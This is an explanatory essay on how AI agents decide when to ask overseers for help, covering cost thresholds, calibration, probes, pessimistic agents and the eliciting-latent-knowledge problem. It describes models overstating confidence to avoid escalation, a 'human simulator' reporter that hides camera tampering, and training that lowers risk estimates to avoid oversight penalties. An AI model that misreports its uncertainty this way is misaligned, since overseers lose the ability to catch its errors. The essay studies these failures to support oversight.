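# Honest reports of an AI model's own uncertainty and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

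## Asking for help, confidence and latent knowledge

An AI model that does work for people, such as booking hotels, changing code or approving loans, can often either act alone or ask for help. Asking for help (many papers say *deferring* or *escalating*) means handing a decision to an overseer or asking the overseer a question. The overseer is the person or system that answers such requests and judges the model's behaviour in training. Overseers who cannot check every action rely on the model to ask when it is unsure, so the arrangement is safe only to the extent that the model is willing to reveal its uncertainty.

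Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it believes about facts its overseers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI safety. The problem remains unsolved. A model's doubt about its own next action seems to be the same sort of fact, since the overseer needs to know about it but cannot observe it directly. Whether results about ELK also apply to asking for help is less clear, and depends on how both work in detail.

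### When asking pays

Suppose that a wrong action costs L, a request for help costs c, and the action will succeed with probability p. If the model acts, the expected loss is (1 − p)L, because the cost L arises only in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the action fails. If the model asks, the loss is c for certain, provided that the overseer then gets the decision right. Asking pays when

(1 − p)L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

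If an error takes twenty minutes to repair (L = 20) and a question takes one minute of the overseer's time (c = 1), the model should ask whenever p is below 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

| Chance of success, p | Expected loss from acting | Loss from asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 1 | act |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 1 | act |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | no difference |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | ask |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | ask |

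The threshold is high enough that a model that succeeds nine times in ten should still ask. Its failures lead to an average loss of 2 per action, twice the loss from asking a question.

Now suppose the model estimates that the action has a 0.80 chance of success but reports 0.97 to the overseer. The overseer applies the rule to the reported number, calculates an expected loss of 0.6, and lets the model act. If the model's own estimate is right, the expected loss is actually 4, compared with a loss of 1 for asking a question. Over a hundred such decisions, the overseer would expect to lose 60 but would lose about 400.

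Not every misstatement does this damage. If the model had falsely said 0.90, the overseer would still have taken over the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about an older form of the rule, which Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. The overseer therefore needs only a truthful answer about which side of the threshold the probability falls on.

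The rule assumes that p is correct. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against applying Chow's rule to confidence scores estimated from data, because they are inexact. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − c/L is the only optimal threshold for a language model deciding whether to act, if the model's estimate equals its true chance of being correct. It also proves that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. A model that always adds 0.17 to its chances, as in the example above, therefore acts whenever its true chance is above 0.78, including when that chance is between 0.78 and 0.95 and it should escalate.

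DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how common the error is. Eight language models made yes-or-no predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, and then chose whether to implement each prediction or pass it to a human. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed decisions on. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this estimate was above the model's actual accuracy. Because the estimate is inferred from behavior, the result shows that the models acted too readily, but not whether they misjudged their chances of being right or judged them well and behaved as if they were better. An overseer would lose the same amount either way, but the remedy would presumably be better self-knowledge in the first case and honesty in the second.

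The threshold of 0.95 also rests on the assumption that the overseer never errs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption and considers a small model that can hand its work to a larger one, which is right with probability q. Asking now incurs a loss of c plus the expected loss from the helper's mistakes, (1 − q)L, so the threshold for a finished piece of work becomes q − c/L. (Earlier in the work the threshold is higher, because finishing alone would take more computation.) With L = 20, c = 1 and a helper that is right 90% of the time, the model should ask when its chance of success is below 0.85. If the helper is right 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.75, and a model with a 0.80 chance of success does better to go ahead. Asking is therefore worthwhile only when the helper is better placed to decide. Shaikh also bounds the loss from following an imperfect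 estimate by how far the estimate is from the truth, and singles out "confidently wrong" predictions as the failure that limits the whole scheme.

### Credence, stated confidence, calibration and probes

People would ordinarily call both numbers in the example, 0.80 and 0.97, "confidence", so it helps to have separate words for them.

A *credence* is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls a degree of belief. Someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Here the claim is usually "my action will succeed". Philosophers link credence to action through betting. If someone has a credence of 0.8 in a claim, it is acceptable for them to pay up to $80 for a ticket that wins $100 if the claim is true. The link is loose, as *Bayesian Epistemology* acknowledges, because a person who hates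 the anxiety of gambling may refuse a bet she is confident of winning. Language models raise the same difficulty, because a model that acts boldly may be confident that its action will succeed or may only have learned to act boldly.

*Stated confidence* is the probability or verbal hedge that a model puts in its output. Researchers usually get it by asking the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, the prompt shows the model its own earlier answer and has it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). This scale is too coarse for the worked example, because the threshold of 0.95 falls in the middle of the top range. Models also tend to choose numbers near the top of the scale. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports from earlier studies that models asked simply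 for their confidence usually answered between 80% and 100%.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested how far a model's stated confidence departs from its credence. It collected many responses from a model about the same case, inferred the belief that best explained all of them, and compared how well that belief and a single stated probability predicted the other responses. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. For weak models it had much less, and their beliefs were also less coherently related to their actions. This is encouraging about capable models, but the evidence is about what a model states when asked for a probability, and a model may answer differently if training has rewarded it for high numbers.

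A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the claims it gives 80%, 80 in every 100 turn out true. Average figures can hide large errors in particular conditions. In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini estimated that it was right 80% of the time and was right 78% of the time, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. Calibration can also be useless for deciding when to ask for help. A model that is right 78% of the time and gives 0.78 for every action is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which actions need help. A report can also be honest without being calibrated, if it matches a credence that is wrong.

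A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output, to predict a property such as whether the model's answer is correct. For example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) records 2,048 numbers at each of 29 depths in the network, at the last word of the question and before the model has generated anything, and looks for a flat boundary that separates one kind of case from another. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether code the model had yet to write would pass its tests. Given one task the model would pass and one it would fail, the probe scored the first higher about 88% of the time. Prompt length alone ranked the pair correctly about 66% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

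Such a prediction is one example of an internal confidence signal, a quantity computed from activations, token probabilities or repeated samples that predicts whether the model is right. Calling this signal the model's credence goes too far. A probe learns from examples of success and failure, so a good score shows that the activations contain information about success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* cautions that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. The signal can also differ from the model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on a forecasting model recovered a well-calibrated signal, while the probabilities the model stated were overconfident. If this pattern is common, some overconfidence is a problem of reporting, which is the subject of ELK.

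### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they build an AI system to do it. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will record if the system carries them out. People judge a range of predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video people would like.

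Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. The predicted video looks fine, so the people approve. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. This is the latent knowledge of the title. More cameras would catch the cruder tricks, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding them, but they are reluctant to depend on them. The owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system, while that system kept searching for plans that look good on whatever sensors there are.

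*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the predictor what it knows through a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. The reporter learns to give the answers those people give. The hope is that it will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

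The trouble is that two quite different reporters would come through this training with full marks.

The *direct translator* answers from the model's own picture of the world. The predictor may record what is at each coordinate in the room, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The direct translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and converts them into the person's terms. The *human simulator* answers as the human evaluator would. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a robber leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal and the question is whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

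In the training cases, people could see what had happened, so their conclusions matched the truth. Both reporters therefore answered every case correctly, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors) had no basis in the data for favoring either one. Real data would be worse, because people sometimes label cases wrongly. Training would then penalize the direct translator for giving the true answer, but not the human simulator, which would reproduce the person's mistake.

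Adding training cases where an honest reporter and one that simulates a human would disagree can rule out only some simulators. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, with the operator supplying the correct answers. This catches a reporter that simulates the person who was fooled, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. The second simulator goes wrong only on tricks beyond human understanding, which no human can put in the training set. AI assistants can help people understand more tricks by teaching them, but the same problem remains for any tricks people still can't understand.

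Another idea is to penalise complex reporters. The direct translator needs a kind of dictionary between the predictor's terms and ours, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, so the penalty ought to favour the translator. It probably would if the predictor's model of the world were much like ours. If that model is vastly larger or stranger, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

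These worst-case arguments show that training could produce the human simulator and that good marks would not reveal it, but not that training would produce it. Christiano and colleagues think it "not obvious" whether gradient descent would find the human simulator or an honest model. Christiano put the odds that some training method solves the problem even in the worst case at about 50%. Later, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model.

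### From the diamond to the model's own doubt

Friedl and colleagues point out that a fact is latent *for* somebody, and that in ELK it is latent for whoever asks the questions. In their running example, an AI reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so developers can check the AI's answers about temperature but not about sunshine, even though it may infer the sunshine rather well from the other readings. A fact can also be latent for people who have all the data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator, who receives every point but cannot interpret them, while the drone's software identifies the shapes of the objects around it. Developers who have a complete record of a model's activations are in much the same position as the operator when they try to work out the model's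 confidence.

Both reporters can also answer with probabilities instead of yes or no. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues move the problem to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, where the predictor reasons about individual cells and people see only how many cells are alive in each large block. The questions there have the form "What's the probability that" a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities the predictor gives to the histories in which the object is there. The human simulator works out what people would observe and reports the probability they would infer from it. In the vault example, suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance that the diamond on the pedestal is real, but the video would leave a person 99% sure that it is. The direct translator reports 0.30 and the human simulator reports 0.99.

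The same problem arises when a model decides whether to ask for help. For example, a model might finish a change to a payment system with tidy code that passes all the tests. An overseer who looked at it would put the chance of success at 0.97, but the model's credence is 0.80 because the tests leave out a kind of refund that the change may break. A direct translator would report 0.80 and, at the costs used above, hand the decision over, while a human simulator would report 0.97 and go ahead. On simpler changes, where the overseer would have noticed the refunds too, both would report 0.80, and an overseer who had seen only those changes would have no reason to distrust the model.

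Overseers of a payment system learn the outcome when refunds fail and customers complain, whereas the owners of the vault may never learn that their diamond is a fake. Models may also have the necessary self-knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses the two reporters alongside earlier evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and concludes that relevant knowledge is often present before it appears reliably in the output. When a model must reveal its own doubt, it remains unclear whether training has produced a direct translator of its credence or a simulator of the overseer's.

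## Agents that compute when to ask and models that learn when to ask

A model can misstate its doubt only if its decision to ask for help depends on a statement of that doubt. In some designs, programmers instead write every step of the decision. The program calculates how badly things could go, compares the result with a threshold, and calls for help if the result exceeds it. These designs come from the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards which actions to take.

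Such agents usually learn by trial and error, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards forever, any given event will eventually either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. Cohen and his co-authors therefore leave the exploring to a mentor, an overseer who can choose actions for the agent.

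### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a large set of *world-models*. Each one is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action, it assigns a probability to every possible observation and reward. The agent starts by giving each world-model a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every step:

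new weight of a world-model ∝ its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the agent has observed.

The updated weights are called the *posterior*. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and selects them from the top until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. For every possible policy, meaning a complete plan for choosing actions, it then finds the lowest value that any selected world-model predicts. Value is expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. The agent adopts the policy whose lowest value is highest, and Y denotes that worst-case value.

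As an illustration, suppose a delivery robot can take the road or cross a frozen lake, and has three world-models left.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice is thick | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The ice is thin in places | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both routes end in a crash | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the robot considers only the two ice models, which together have a weight of 0.96. At worst the road is worth 0.5 and the lake 0.2, so it takes the road, and Y = 0.5. A robot that chose by the average over all three models would cross the lake, which averages 0.68 against 0.55 for the road.

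Whether to ask is a separate calculation. The agent also keeps a posterior over models of the mentor, which it updates only when the mentor acts. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and works out the value X of doing what that mentor would do in that world. It also draws a random positive margin Z, for example a number between 0 and 2. It asks the mentor if

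X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would cross the lake. If it draws the thick-ice model, X is 0.9, which is 0.4 more than Y. It then asks if a random margin, spread evenly between 0 and 2, is below 0.4, which happens one time in five. If it draws either of the other models, X is below Y and it doesn't ask. Its chance of asking at this step is 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the designers raised β to 0.97, the robot would have to consider the crash model too. Both routes would then be worth 0 at worst, so the robot would be certain to ask.

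The margin is random and can be arbitrarily close to zero, so that the agent will eventually ask if the mentor keeps looking even slightly better. Because the margin is always positive, the agent stops asking once the mentor no longer looks better. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the chance of asking tends to zero and the agent's own policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

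Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event E that the world-models are rich enough to recognise. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the starting weight of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on E. The mentor might still cause E, but if the mentor can be trusted not to, then E will probably never happen. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

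The proof uses a hypothetical copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and gives no reward from then on. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the copy's weight stays at c times the true world's. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the copy into account, so any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent will prefer a policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there isn't one, it will ask.

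The guarantee can require a β very close to 1. If the double's starting weight, c × w, is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that the mentor could act alone for a while first, which would raise the weight of the truth. They also assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's real policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The performance results hold in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach it.

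The doubt that leads the agent to ask a question is the relation between the program variables X, Y and Z. The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward, but a fixed comparison determines whether it asks. Nobody needs to ask the agent how confident it is, and no training has rewarded it for giving one answer over another.

This doesn't solve the SmartVault problem. The agent is cautious about losing reward, and if its reward depends on a camera, some world-models will predict a high reward for tampering with the camera. Cohen and Hutter argue informally, without claiming to have settled the matter, that pessimism helps here too, because other plausible world-models tie reward to the operators' satisfaction and so predict a low value for tampering, and the agent acts on the lowest prediction.

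Cohen and colleagues describe another agent, called Mentee, that decides when to ask by estimating how much its posterior would change if it let the mentor explore for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. It also eventually stops asking, and in the limit performs at least as well as the mentor.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses no world-models. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and never uses a reward. It learns only what the mentor would do in the states where it asks. Each state is a list of n numbers that describes the agent's whole situation.

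At each step a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest unfamiliar state in which it asked before and the mentor chose that action. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random times to give the learning algorithm fresh examples.

This works only if similar actions are appropriate in nearby states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent borrows the mentor's action from another state, the harm is at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. Their example is two X-rays with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer if the spots are otherwise alike. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a sensible description of the states would have to place the two X-rays far apart.

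Plaut and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then act separately. An agent that makes one irreversible mistake early falls further behind at every later step, so low regret requires avoiding such mistakes. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Because the exponent is below 1, both approach zero per step as T grows. They believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for agents that face irreversible errors and infinitely many states.

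The exponent is only just below 1 when n is large. Leaving out constant factors, the bound on questions works out as follows.

| Numbers in a state, n | Exponent | Steps with a question, first million | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10^404 |

If each state were described by a hundred numbers, an agent that met the bound exactly would hardly ever act without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues mention that having earlier examples could improve this a great deal, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of states with its own questions.

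They also assume that the agent observes the full state, that it knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that it measures distances perfectly. They compare the last assumption to having a perfect detector for inputs unlike any seen before, which nobody has built. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The agent will ask about an easy decision in an unfamiliar situation and may not ask about a hard one in a familiar situation, because distance from earlier cases isn't a credence. But the program again calculates this quantity and uses it directly, so the agent doesn't have to report anything.

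### A language model that writes down its own doubt

A language model writes a request for help the same way it writes any other text, piece by piece. Training has adjusted billions of parameters to make its outputs score well, and none of them is labelled Y or ε. The model asks a question because training has made one a likely output in that context. Engineers can add instructions about when to ask, but the model still has to generate any number those instructions refer to.

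*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested instructions of this kind on five models. At every step, the model must reason first and then give its *request uncertainty*, a number u from 0 to 1. Zero means the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the model would be guessing at a preference the user probably has, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then explains its number, chooses an action, and gives a second number for its confidence that the action will help complete the task. If u is 0.5 or more, the action must be a request for clarification.

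The tasks took place in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Matsnev removed details from half of the requests, such as the colour of a product or the place where a mug should go. If a model asked about one of these incomplete requests, it received the full version and carried on.

| Model | Shop: incomplete requests it asked about | Shop: questions that were warranted | Household: incomplete requests it asked about | Household: questions that were warranted |
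|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 24% | 73% | 71% |

Matsnev combines the two percentages into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. For comparison, Matsnev also tested the same models with a prompt that asked for only a single confidence number but still let them ask questions. The separate number for request uncertainty raised the average F1 score from about 0.39 to 0.68 in the household and from about 0.18 to 0.46 in the shop.

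That is a large improvement over a weak starting point. Half of the requests were incomplete, so a model that always asked would score 0.67, nearly as high as the household average and well above the shop average. Accuracy is more informative, because a model that always asked would be right only half the time. In the household, the five models made the right choice on 62% to 76% of tasks. In the shop, GLM-4.7 reached 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B got only 21%, because it asked about most of the complete requests and few of the incomplete ones.

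The rule for asking compares a number with a threshold, much like the rules in the calculating agents, but here the model writes the number, u, itself. Matsnev also ran the test with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. If u were a fixed measurement, raising the threshold could not increase the number of questions. Yet when the threshold in the shop rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of incomplete requests that GLM-4.7 asked about rose from 64% to 83%, and DeepSeek's share rose from 58% to 70%. Some of this may be chance, as each run had only about a hundred tasks. But the models read the threshold in the prompt before they wrote u, so it could have changed what they wrote.

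Request uncertainty is also only part of what an overseer needs to know, because a model can be likely to fail even when the request is clear. The second number, the model's confidence in its action, covers this risk, but it triggered no questions and was badly inflated. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate in every set of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Matsnev suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. The results fit that explanation and an honest mistake equally well, because the experiment had no independent measure of what the models believed.

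Writing the extra numbers may also make agents worse at their tasks. GPT-5.1's success rate on a third set of tasks, which used copies of real websites, fell from 32% with the single confidence number to 19% with the full instructions. The average over all models and tasks, though, fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be chance. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to express these kinds of uncertainty instead of prompting for them, and cites a small model whose accuracy at asking for clarification rose from 36.5% to 65.2% after training. Such training can improve a model's questions wherever somebody can tell a good question from a bad one, but it also makes the number the model reports depend even more on what training has rewarded.

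### Why not build the calculating kind?

Even if calculating when to ask avoids the honesty problem, engineers can't rely on it alone, because the calculations are impossible for any environment of realistic complexity. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent's choices by working through every possible future up to some horizon. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before it and the agent needs its values to within 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, that makes 8^459 futures, a number with more than 400 digits. The agent also has to work out how well each world-model predicted the entire past, and there may be infinitely many world-models. Plaut and colleagues also describe the posterior in a related method by Kosoy as intractable without strong assumptions.

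Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only when its world-models are very simple, and hope that approximations that need less computation will keep its guarantees in practice. The natural approximation today would be a neural network trained to predict observations and rewards. But the safety theorem depends on the doubles, the world-models that match the truth until disaster strikes. Exact updating keeps each double's weight at a fixed fraction of the truth's. A network that ignored the doubles would predict every training case as well as one that allowed for them, so gradient descent on prediction errors wouldn't favour the network that allowed for them. Overseers who looked only at a network's predictions couldn't tell which kind it was, just as they couldn't tell the direct translator from the human simulator.

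The estimate of what could go wrong would also become an output again. In the payment example, engineers could train it only on changes whose results they knew. On a harder change, the estimate might draw on what the rest of the network has worked out about refunds, or it might just be the value that was usually right for tidy code with passing tests. In the second case, the program would do its comparison correctly but fail to ask.

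The problem would be worse if engineers trained the whole system together and penalised it for asking the overseer. Gradient descent could then reduce the penalty by lowering the risk estimate, while the rest of the network still represented the risk.

A learned measure of distance has a similar weakness. A new change to the payment system might differ from an earlier one by a single line about refunds and be almost identical in every feature that mattered in the training examples. The agent would then treat the new change as familiar.

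The objection does suggest a better design, in which engineers train the estimate for accuracy alone and ordinary code makes the comparison that decides whether to ask. The estimate may still be wrong, but training won't have favoured estimates that lead to fewer questions. External triggers that use a language model's token probabilities partly follow this design. They depend less on the model reporting its doubt and more on the estimate being accurate in unfamiliar situations, where training gives the least evidence of its accuracy.

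## What makes a report of uncertainty honest

Training an estimate for accuracy brings it closer to what happens. A report is honest when it matches what the model believes, so a report can be either accurate or honest without being both. In the payment example, an overseer might use "the model's confidence" to mean any of the following, shown with invented figures.

| Quantity | Payment example | Meaning |
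|---|---|---|
| Objective chance of success | 0.70 | How often changes like this one succeed |
| Credence | 0.80 | The probability the model itself gives to success |
| Internal confidence signal | 0.75 | The output of a probe on the model's activations |
| Stated confidence | 0.97 | The number the model writes |
| Act of asking | none | The model goes ahead alone |

The new code either breaks refunds or it doesn't, so the objective chance that it breaks them depends on which changes count as similar to it. Here, a change counts as similar if the model couldn't tell it apart from the new code with the information it has.

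The model in the table is overconfident by 0.10, the difference between its credence and the objective chance. It also overstates its credence by 0.17, which is dishonest. The probe's output differs from the credence by 0.05, although it is closer than the credence to the objective chance. An overseer who kept records would find that changes with a stated confidence of 0.97 succeed only 70% of the time. The overseer could work out the total gap of 0.27 from these records, but not how much of it was error and how much was dishonesty.

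A model's decisions can also diverge from its stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small language models how confident they were in their answers. Separately, they let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing. Under these rules, answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet when the models stated confidence of 90% or more, they passed 27% of the time. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in larger models, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

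Going ahead without asking isn't dishonest in itself. A model with a credence of 0.80 may go ahead because it has underestimated how much harm an error would do. Its threshold for going ahead is then too low, but it may still report 0.80 if the overseer asks.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues describe an agent's environment with a causal model, which lists the relevant variables, the influences between them and the probabilities involved. They use one causal model for the environment as it really is and another for the environment as the agent believes it to be. Suppose someone asks about a quantity Y, and the agent has observed o and answers y. The answer is *truthful* if

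Y = y,

and it is *honest* if, for every other possible value y′,

P_agent(Y = y | o) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | o).

P_agent stands for the probabilities in the agent's own causal model. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, whether or not it is right.

Their example is a football referee who rules on offside by relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee follows them, his call is honest but not truthful, though nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, but their reports are always correct. When they report that a goal was onside, he disregards them and rules it out. This call is also honest, but the referee had all the information he needed and went wrong because he mistakenly distrusted the linesmen. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and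 truthful answers coincide for agents that are capable and well informed enough.

The definition depends on how the agent reads the question. Suppose an overseer asks how many of the next 100 refunds will fail, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to none, 0.3 to ten and 0.1 to fifty. Friedl and colleagues list four possible readings of such a question:

- Is there a number that the model believes to be the right one? With only 0.6 on its favourite, perhaps not.
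- What is the model's credence in each number? The answer is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
- What number does the model expect on average? The answer is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.
- What is the model's best guess? The answer is none.

They adopt the best-guess reading, partly because language models mostly make plain assertions in conversation. They note that the other readings would need their own definitions of honesty.

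A model's best guess is not enough to decide whether it should ask or act. The model can honestly answer "no refunds will fail" while giving a probability of 0.4 to at least ten failures. If the question is whether the change will work, "yes" is an honest best guess at a credence of either 0.51 or 0.99. With the costs used earlier, the model should ask at 0.51 and act at 0.99.

The matching definition for credences is straightforward. A stated probability r that the action will succeed is honest if

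r = P_agent(success | o).

If the probability on the right came from the true causal model instead, it would be the objective chance in the table above, and the equation would define an accurate report. A yes-or-no outcome also removes one of the ambiguities, because the expected value equals the credence if success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

In practice an overseer can settle for less than an exact match, since only the side of the threshold matters to the decision. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) sets a stricter standard, calling a model honest only if it can communicate everything it represents internally and won't misrepresent any of it. By this standard, a model that has represented a problem with refunds but can't put it into words isn't yet honest, even if everything it writes is sincere.

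### Calibration without honesty

None of these definitions includes calibration. Suppose a model carries out 100 actions, 50 easy and 50 hard, and succeeds at 49 of the easy ones and 21 of the hard ones. If it states a confidence of 0.70 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports, like those of the earlier model that always gave 0.78, don't help anyone choose which actions to check.

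The *Brier score* captures what is missing. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. Murphy showed in 1973, in work on weather forecasting, that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, one first groups the actions by stated probability. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the success rate in each group. Despite the name, a lower value is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, so it is high if the reports separate likely successes from likely failures. *Uncertainty* depends only on the tasks. With an overall success rate of 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

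The table compares the model that always states 0.70 with two others on the same 100 actions. The last two columns give the total loss if each question adds 1, each error adds 20 or 3, and the overseer is always right. The thresholds for asking are then 0.95 and 0.67, respectively.

| Model | Stated, easy | Stated, hard | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Loss, errors cost 20 | Loss, errors cost 3 |
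|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 100 | 90 |
| Discriminating | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.132 | 70 | 53 |
| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.177 | 70 | 90 |

The constant model asks about every action if errors are serious and about none if they are minor. The discriminating model is no better calibrated, but it asks only about the hard actions. The overconfident model distinguishes hard actions from easy ones just as well, and at the higher threshold its overconfidence does no harm. At the lower threshold it takes the hard actions without asking and loses as much as the constant model.

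Real models can look good for the same reason as the constant one. Ghosh and colleagues applied the split to 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After adjustment for calibration, stated confidence had a reliability of 0.002, against 0.008 for a score based on how often ten sampled answers agreed, so stated confidence looked better on calibration alone. But its resolution was 0.032, half that of sampled agreement (0.064), and its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, adjusted stated confidence never rose above 0.5. The models all came from one family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to much larger ones.

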